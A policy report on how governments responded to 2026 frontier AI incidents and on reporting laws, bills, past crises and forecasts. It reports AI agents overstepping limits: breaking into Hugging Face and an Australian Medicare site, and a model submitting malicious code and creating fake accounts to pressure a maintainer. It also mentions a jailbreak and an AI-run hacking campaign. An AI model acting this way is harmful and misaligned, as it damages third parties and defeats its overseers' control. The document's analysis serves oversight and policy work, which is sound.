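On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agent was in an internal test that, in OpenAI's words, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". OpenAI begins its account of how it learned of the Australian breach with this incident, so the search that found the Medicare record may have begun as a response to it.

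Two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, reacted within two days by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Companies would have to keep the technical ability to carry out such an order and report serious incidents within 15 days. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

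Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the bill might not cover the incident behind it. A reportable incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but the agent broke into Hugging Face during such a test. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and this model was unreleased. The sponsors may have written most of the text before OpenAI's disclosure, with a different failure in mind, which would explain why the bill appeared so quickly and why it fits the incident poorly.

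Nobody in Congress formally demanded answers from OpenAI until September. In a letter dated 9 September, 50 days after the disclosure, Senator Josh Hawley cited "new, disturbing evidence" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Hawley asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October for answers. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the safety of OpenAI's models.

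Hawley had moved much faster a year earlier, when he opened his inquiry into Meta's chatbots one day after the Reuters report. That case involved children and a written company policy, which may explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Congress is usually away for most of August. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) also linked the timing of the senators' questions partly to an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who had announced his resignation over safety that week.

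Also that week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. By 5 December, 137 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the federal government had announced no order against the company over Hugging Face. The Kill Switch Act was still in a House committee in late November. Lieu wants it to pass before the current Congress ends in January, when his party takes control of the House and he joins its leadership.

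### When officials knew before the public

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It says no harm resulted.

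The institute replayed the scenario and in October published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which found that newer Claude models attacked less often. Anthropic published an assessment the same month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Reaction times mean little here, because the official body that would normally ask the questions had set up the test. In the Australian case, the company that caused the breach was clearly separate from the government that suffered it. The institute can study a model and advise ministers, but it isn't a regulator and can't order Anthropic to change one.

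In one case, American officials seem to have acted before the public knew anything. OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and had told the US government. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, then asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The New York Times reported the request in early December, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

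The first-response lag is negative when measured from that report. The request was not an order, so it does not end the binding-restraint lag. On 5 December the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against misuse. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories may make the same discoveries.

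This case involved a dangerous capability rather than a misbehaving agent, so it is less comparable to the others. Still, the companies went to the government themselves, and the matter reached an agency that understood it immediately, whereas in Australia a message about a vulnerability went to a public inbox. Who received the warning may explain much of the difference in speed, though no outside source has said how long the National Security Agency took to make its request.

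Cases like this also make it harder to claim that governments respond slowly to frontier-model failures, because a quiet request that works may never be reported in the news or added to a list of AI incidents.

### Who has to be told, and how soon

Until 2026, developers that found a failure of this kind mostly decided for themselves whom to tell. Under several new laws, part of that decision is no longer theirs. The table also includes the American bill and the Australian plan for comparison.

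| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Duty in force since August 2025; Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
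| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | 15 days | Bill in committee |
| Australia's planned standards | The government | "Rapidly" | Law planned for 2027 |

The RAISE Act cannot have applied to any incident in 2026. The accounts of the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents mention no report or penalty under the EU or Californian law. California keeps individual reports confidential, so a company could have filed one without the public knowing. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, which may show how many reports it received.

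The Medicare breach probably fell outside the Californian law in any case. SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. They also include a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Copying some files from a statistics website fits none of these descriptions. The Hugging Face incident looks like a closer case, but it began in a test of hacking, so OpenAI could readily argue that the law doesn't cover it.

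The EU rule has a lower threshold. It defines serious incidents to include serious harm to property or health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. But the EU regulates models that companies place on its market, so its rules don't clearly cover an unreleased model that breaks into a server in Australia.

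If all these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach and had run from 12 August, when OpenAI had it on record, the company would have had to report by 15 August under New York's rule, 17 August under the European code and 27 August under California's rule. It sent its email on 10 September, so the laws would have brought the report forward by 14 to 26 days. They would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because a reporting deadline starts only when the company knows about the breach. To shorten that period, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents while they run.

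The reports would also have gone to officials in Sacramento, Brussels or New York. No current law requires a developer in San Francisco to tell the Australian government that its agent has been inside an Australian computer. Officials who received a report might pass it on, but the Australian government would depend on their goodwill.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Under a fixed rule, a company doesn't have to choose between embarrassing itself and keeping quiet, and its competitors have to report too. Some rule looks overdue given the scale of the problem. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for other incidents.

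A duty to report could backfire if companies expect charges for whatever they find, because they would then have a reason not to look very hard. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it looked, and the discovery led to calls for prosecution. The Australian plan partly avoids this problem by penalising the failure to notify as well as the failure to keep a model safe, so hiding an incident adds to a company's risk. How well that works would depend on whether the penalty for not reporting is larger than the penalty for the incident, and on whether anyone else could discover the incident. Kwon admitted that perhaps nobody else would have discovered the Medicare breach.

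### Three proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, but none is law.

The FRONTIER Act, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, sets no binding federal safety standards. As introduced, it would have stopped states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas including incident reporting, which could have undercut laws like California's. According to Trahan's summary of a revised version, dated 19 November, the bill would keep state laws that protect people better and override only weaker ones.

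Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which resembles the drug law of 1938. This check would have come too late to prevent the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, because the model that broke in had not been released.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further by stationing government evaluators inside AI companies and making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Evaluators on the premises might have heard about the Medicare breach in August. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, so even a law passed in January 2027 would have little effect before the middle of 2028.

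Hawley and Van Hollen both named the Hugging Face incident in their letters, but these proposals are less closely connected to it. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Trahan and Obernolte published in June, before OpenAI had disclosed either incident. The SAFE AI Act's rule on liability to third parties describes the position of Hugging Face and Services Australia almost exactly, but its sponsors may not have had them in mind. No particular incident explains the MONITOR Act, and its main requirement would have missed the most famous incident.

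### What Grok had that these cases lacked

Grok brought a block within about a week, while the most serious frontier incidents brought letters, hearings and bills. Four differences might explain this.

| | Grok, January 2026 | Medicare breach | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Women and children in the pictures | No identified patient | A technology company |
| Public evidence | Posts that anyone on X could see | OpenAI's internal records | OpenAI's internal records and its published account |
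| Responsible regulator | Several, with power over X | None for AI developers | None for AI developers |
| Existing offence or rule | Obscenity, platform and privacy laws | Uncertain | Hacking laws that presume a human culprit |

The lack of a regulator and an applicable rule best explains why nobody restrained OpenAI. Indonesia's ministry could block Grok by pointing to one prohibited image. An Australian official who wanted to act as quickly on 24 September had no comparable rule to apply, however angry the prime minister was. This fits the view that fast restraint depends on having an applicable rule and authority over the right company.

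Officials would also have struggled to say what an order should stop. Grok was still making pictures when Indonesia blocked it, so a block could prevent some of the harm. The Medicare agent had finished its task three months before anyone in government heard about it. Blocking ChatGPT in Australia would have punished OpenAI's customers without affecting the agent, which was internal and never on sale. A useful order would have had to apply to OpenAI's testing in the United States, for example by requiring the company to cut such agents off from the internet, and Australia had no evident power to issue such an order.

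Visible victims may matter more for the first response than for restraint. The same developer had two similar incidents in one summer. In Australia, where the victim was the government itself, Kwon appeared before a committee within 12 days of the news. Congress took 50 days to send its first formal questions about Hugging Face. This fits the earlier pattern of officials reacting quickly to a faked president and an insulted prime minister, but the two countries' politics differ too much for one comparison to be conclusive.

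Whether the evidence was public affected who controlled the timing. In January, reporters could test Grok every day and catch X breaking its promises, which kept up the pressure. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat an internal training run, so journalists and officials have depended mostly on the company's account of what its agents did. By 6 October, the number of Australian government websites involved had risen to at least five, a figure the committee learned from OpenAI.

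## What past crises and forecasts suggest about a serious frontier failure

An AI failure that shut down hospitals or nearly caused a massacre would have few direct precedents. Evidence about how governments might respond comes from crises in other fields, surveys of experts, and an order the US government gave Anthropic in June 2026.

### Three crises and four factors

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, asked how a crisis could lead to international rules on AI. Their report for Chatham House, a policy institute in London, compares the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. It explains the different outcomes by four factors:

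- framing, or whether people see an isolated fault or a shared threat that calls for exceptional measures
- authority, or whether somebody can decide quickly and others accept the decision
- institutional pathways, meaning the laws, forums and emergency procedures that turn a decision into action
- incentives, or whether enough powerful people and countries gain from keeping the reform.

In 2008 all four were favourable. Banks in every major economy were in trouble at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers and understood how a panic spreads. They rescued banks within weeks, but new rules took much longer. Congress passed the main American reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010, almost two years after Lehman Brothers collapsed. Poorer countries had little say in the international rules that followed.

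WannaCry was a malicious program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, including machines at over a third of the trusts in Britain's National Health Service. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by buying a domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises. Little changed internationally, because no institution had authority over the problem.

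COVID-19 did far more harm, with over seven million deaths in official figures, but governments disputed its origin and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization (WHO) could not make them cooperate. Chatham House treats the response as the failure that governments should avoid repeating. That may be slightly too harsh, since WHO members adopted a binding pandemic agreement in 2025. But the agreement came more than five years after the outbreak, cannot be directly enforced, and does not include the United States.

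The amount of harm did not determine how much governance followed. Chatham House concludes that crises speed up existing mechanisms "but rarely create them from scratch". Indonesia's block of Grok and Britain's deepfake offence also fit that description.

The report uses three crises chosen for their differences in global impact, in how closely countries' fates were linked, and in the style of response. This selection illustrates a range of outcomes but is poorly suited to finding their causes. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors, especially when all four were favourable in one case and mostly unfavourable in another. Each crisis was also assessed after its outcome was known, and an authority tends to look legitimate after its decisions have worked. Choosing famous crises leaves out those that faded before anybody called them a crisis.

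### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Two nuclear accidents seven years apart offer a closer comparison. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. The American regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning, and by December the industry had set up its own inspection body. Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but they signed no treaty.

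On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread fallout across Europe. Workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days later, before Moscow admitted the accident. Within five months governments had agreed to two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and the other on assistance.

Governments could move that fast because they already had a competent agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Soviet Union was a member, both sides in the Cold War trusted the agency's experts, and its staff knew how to draft a treaty. Without it, governments would first have had to agree on where to meet and whose experts to believe.

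But the IAEA also existed in 1979, and in 2011, when Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. In Chernobyl's case, the agency existed, the harm reached many countries from one identifiable source, and the law had an obvious gap, since nothing had obliged Moscow to warn its neighbours. The conventions that governments adopted quickly also dealt with the easier part of the problem. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994.

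These accidents feature in debates about AI partly because they are famous and well documented, which is a weak reason to expect AI failures to follow the same pattern. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects objections to the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI": AI develops faster than institutions respond, private companies play a leading role, and governments don't agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. AI failures also leave no fallout to detect. Sweden could measure radiation from Chernobyl while Moscow was hiding the accident, but Australia might never have found the agent in its Medicare portal.

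The nuclear record suggests that any early AI treaty would probably require countries or companies to notify each other of incidents. Countries would agree on even this faster if they already had a draft. Chatham House recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements, citing a 2016 deal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons. American officials had a full draft of that deal years before it was politically possible.

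### The American order against two Anthropic models

The US government has already restrained a frontier model very quickly, even though no one had been harmed. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had directed it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Officials believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, for Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the danger but disabled both models for all customers.

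The department's legal basis was export control, the power to restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of that power against a particular frontier model. The department did not have to show that anyone had been harmed. The public seems to have learned of the jailbreak and the order at the same time, which makes the binding-restraint lag about zero.

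Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had passed the warning to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Jassy had access to the president's staff, and his warning got a response that the Consumer Federation of America's letter about Grok Imagine did not. Officials were also worried about Mythos already, and the president had signed an order on frontier AI and cybersecurity ten days earlier.

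On 30 June, after 18 days, Anthropic said the government had relaxed the controls. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Indonesia had likewise lifted its block on Grok in return for written promises.

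Acting this fast had drawbacks. The order cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems, and Just Security saw it as improvised, without any settled policy to guide it. Politics may also have influenced the choice of target, since Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Export controls also cover only part of the danger. They restrict who may use a model, so they would not have stopped OpenAI's American staff from running the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. That may be one reason the government did not use them against OpenAI in July.

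### The dispute over warning shots

A warning shot is an incident that reveals a much larger future danger while doing limited harm itself. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that many researchers think governments will not accept strict and costly rules until such incidents occur. They reason that a danger that sounds speculative in a report becomes hard to dismiss once it has happened.

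Forecasters at a 2023 workshop estimated a 10% chance that by 2025 the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI, rising to 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first, according to Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*. These estimates are weak evidence because only five or six people answered a typical question. The workshop also defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster that drew a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of five major powers, and officials make such statements easily.

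The best-known reply is *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* by Elmore (2025), who founded the campaign group PauseAI US. Elmore argues that people recognise a warning only if they already understand the danger and know what should follow. Otherwise they will be confused, blame something else or get used to it.

Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Reports arrive one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another a bad software update, and lawyers look for whatever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has stopped following the story, and some are arguing about end-of-life care instead.

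In a related argument quoted in a comment on Elmore's post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern says that because nothing terrible happens in a near miss, some observers conclude that disaster was close and others that the danger was exaggerated. People therefore have to judge whether an event was a warning, and companies have good reasons to prefer the comforting interpretation. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* gives the example of GTG-1002, a hacking campaign in which Anthropic's Claude did much of the work. After the campaign was disclosed, the largest response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

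Some critics expect a warning to make matters worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models AI development as a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. In that race, a disaster would hurt the loser as much as the winner, so learning that the disaster would be worse than expected does not change the advantage of being first.

A warning shot even increases the advantage of winning if each side considers itself the more careful one. Suppose a company believes that disaster has a 10% chance if it wins the race and a 20% chance if its rival does. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, the company's expected loss is 10 if it wins and 20 if its rival wins. If, after a warning shot, the company believes the loss would be 200, the gap between those expected losses doubles from 10 to 20, and so does that part of its reason to hurry. In the model, a warning helps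 only if it is severe enough for governments to change the rewards, for example by making developers liable for harm.

The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Elmore accepts that a shock can move people to act if they are ready for it, and those who expect warning shots to help rarely claim that a shock alone is enough to produce a law. They disagree mainly about how much preparation is needed and who has to do it.

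The cases of 2026 support the view that preparation matters, though mostly preparation within government. To act on a jailbreak, the Commerce Department needed a few officials who took the danger seriously and had a power they could use, but it did not need the public to understand jailbreaks. Australia's plan for a regulator also built on a policy already under way when the government learned of the Medicare breach.

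Elmore's theory shares a weakness with Kingdon's. After any incident, one can always explain action by saying people were prepared, or inaction by saying they weren't. Testing the theory would require a record, made before the incident, of what officials understood and what powers they had. Mengesha's proposed registry would supply some of that record. Governments, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would file their plans for given scenarios, and a public authority would check for gaps.

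In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly want governments to build the capacity to regulate now but avoid heavy rules until the need is clear. That leaves open who decides when it is, which people argue about after every near miss.

### What forecasters and regulators expect

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a large survey that closed two days before the order against Anthropic. AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) estimated when the US, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. The median answer in both groups was a 50% chance by 2030. Experts gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. The June order didn't count because both models were already out.

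The experts also gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happened, they thought there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a crude estimate of about 16% by 2031. That is far below the 50% chance they gave a restricted release by 2030, so they evidently expect governments to act without waiting for a disaster on that scale.

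Experts in an exercise run by the research organisation RAND rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions as the least promising of 11 approaches, according to *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. They preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They may have judged what seems feasible in normal times, and an emergency could change that.

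*AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a conference panel where people who work in regulation named three kinds of shock that might prompt governments to act: AI-enabled cyberattacks, harm to children, and failures of critical infrastructure, particularly in finance. Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute said attacks that once took money, time and expertise now need much less of each. Gill Whitehead, a visiting fellow at Oxford, said society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children". She also thought governments might have to step in if people lost confidence in a bank, and recalled that Silicon Valley Bank collapsed within 48 hours.

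The panel's moderator, Simon MacDougall, added that the biggest event is not always the one that produces regulation. Strait said that in cases involving children, harm in one-to-one conversations is hard to see and its cause is hard to prove. The American lawsuits over chatbot deaths fit his point.

### Predictions for four kinds of failure

The predictions in this table are inferences from all these cases, and the percentages are rough judgements. The predictions are for a model controlled by an American company, and time is measured from the day the news links the model to the event.

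| Failure | Likely first actor | Legal hook | Within a week | Within a year | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teenager's death linked to a frontier chatbot | A US senator or state attorney general | Consumer law; state chatbot laws | Formal demand for information (40%); no binding order (95%) | A state sues the company or tightens its chatbot law (80%) | An American authority orders the company to restrict minors' access within a month |
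| An agent disables hospitals in several countries | National cybersecurity agencies | Emergency cyber powers; export controls; EU AI Act | Binding order restricting the model (50%) | New binding rules in an affected country (70%); a new treaty (5%) | No order within three months, or a treaty within a year |
| A laboratory reports a near miss with no victims | A government AI testing institute | Mostly reporting duties; export controls if security is at stake | No binding order (85%) | Hearings or bills (80%); a new law mainly because of it (10%) | An order within a month, although no released product has an exploitable flaw |
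| Police foil a biological attack planned with a model's help | Police and security services | Terrorism and weapons offences; export controls | Charges against the plotters (90%); binding order restricting the model (40%) | Binding rules on biological safeguards in the US, Britain or the EU (50%) | No restriction or new rule within a year, although a court has heard that the model gave real help |

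One event can't refute a forecast of 50%. The last column therefore lists results that would count against the reasoning behind each forecast.

A teenager's death would be the most familiar of these failures. Senators and attorneys general have taken between one and 50 days to respond to similar news, and by late 2026 new lawsuits were too frequent for each to be a shock. A quick order is more likely in Europe, where data-protection law allows urgent national measures, though even Italy took ten days to act on ChatGPT. The EU AI Act would require a report if the company's model "directly or indirectly" led to a death, according to the definition quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The company could dispute that link, as OpenAI has in the Raine case.

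If hospital systems failed in several countries, the incident would look like WannaCry at first, with technicians restoring systems and nobody sure of the cause. Elmore's intensive-care example shows how long people could blame the wrong cause, and the count of days starts only once they blame an AI model. The developer would then probably switch the agent off voluntarily, which might make a government order seem unnecessary. This is the main reason to put the chance of an order at only 50%, even though the Commerce Department acted in June over a jailbreak.

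If an AI failure disrupts hospitals but they recover within days, it may not be reportable under the EU's AI Act, which requires disruption to infrastructure to be "serious and irreversible". Serious harm to a patient would make it reportable. The Act's remedies include orders, restrictions on distribution and withdrawals, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, so the European Commission could act against a model without a new law. The Commission's slow case against X is a reason to doubt that it would act within a week.

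The estimate for a treaty is low because of the nuclear comparison. Like Chernobyl, this failure would cause harm across borders, but this time governments would have no agency that rival powers already trust and no agreed draft. If they still signed a binding treaty within a year, that would be strong evidence that a bad enough shock can make up for missing institutions.

A laboratory's near miss is the hardest failure for a government to act on, because it usually breaks no law. Under the EU's definition, an incident counts as serious only if it leads to actual harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues for interpreting the reporting duty by its purpose, so that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are reported. Aviation has a clearer rule. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international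 standards require near misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle, which gives airlines less reason to hide them.

The order against Anthropic shows that a government can act before anyone is hurt, but that case involved a product already in wide use, a flaw that an attacker might exploit at once, and an outside executive who raised the alarm. A company's own report that a model misbehaved in testing, and that staff caught it, has none of these features and would probably not prompt government action. The company would present the report as proof that its safeguards work.

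A foiled biological attack would be easier to attribute than a real pandemic, since police could seize the plotter's computer and read the conversations with the AI. Officials could also arrest and charge the plotter, which may satisfy much of the demand for action. The developer would argue that the plotter could have gotten the same help from other models or a library. Anthropic argued in June that other available models carried the same risk as Fable 5, but the government still restricted Fable 5.

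If the plotter had downloaded an open-weight model, a government could not shut off access to it. The chance of an effective restriction within a week would fall close to zero, however frightening the plot. Officials might turn to what they could still control, such as the companies that sell synthetic DNA. Security services could also have known about the plot months before the public, in which case the first restriction on the model might come before the first news report.
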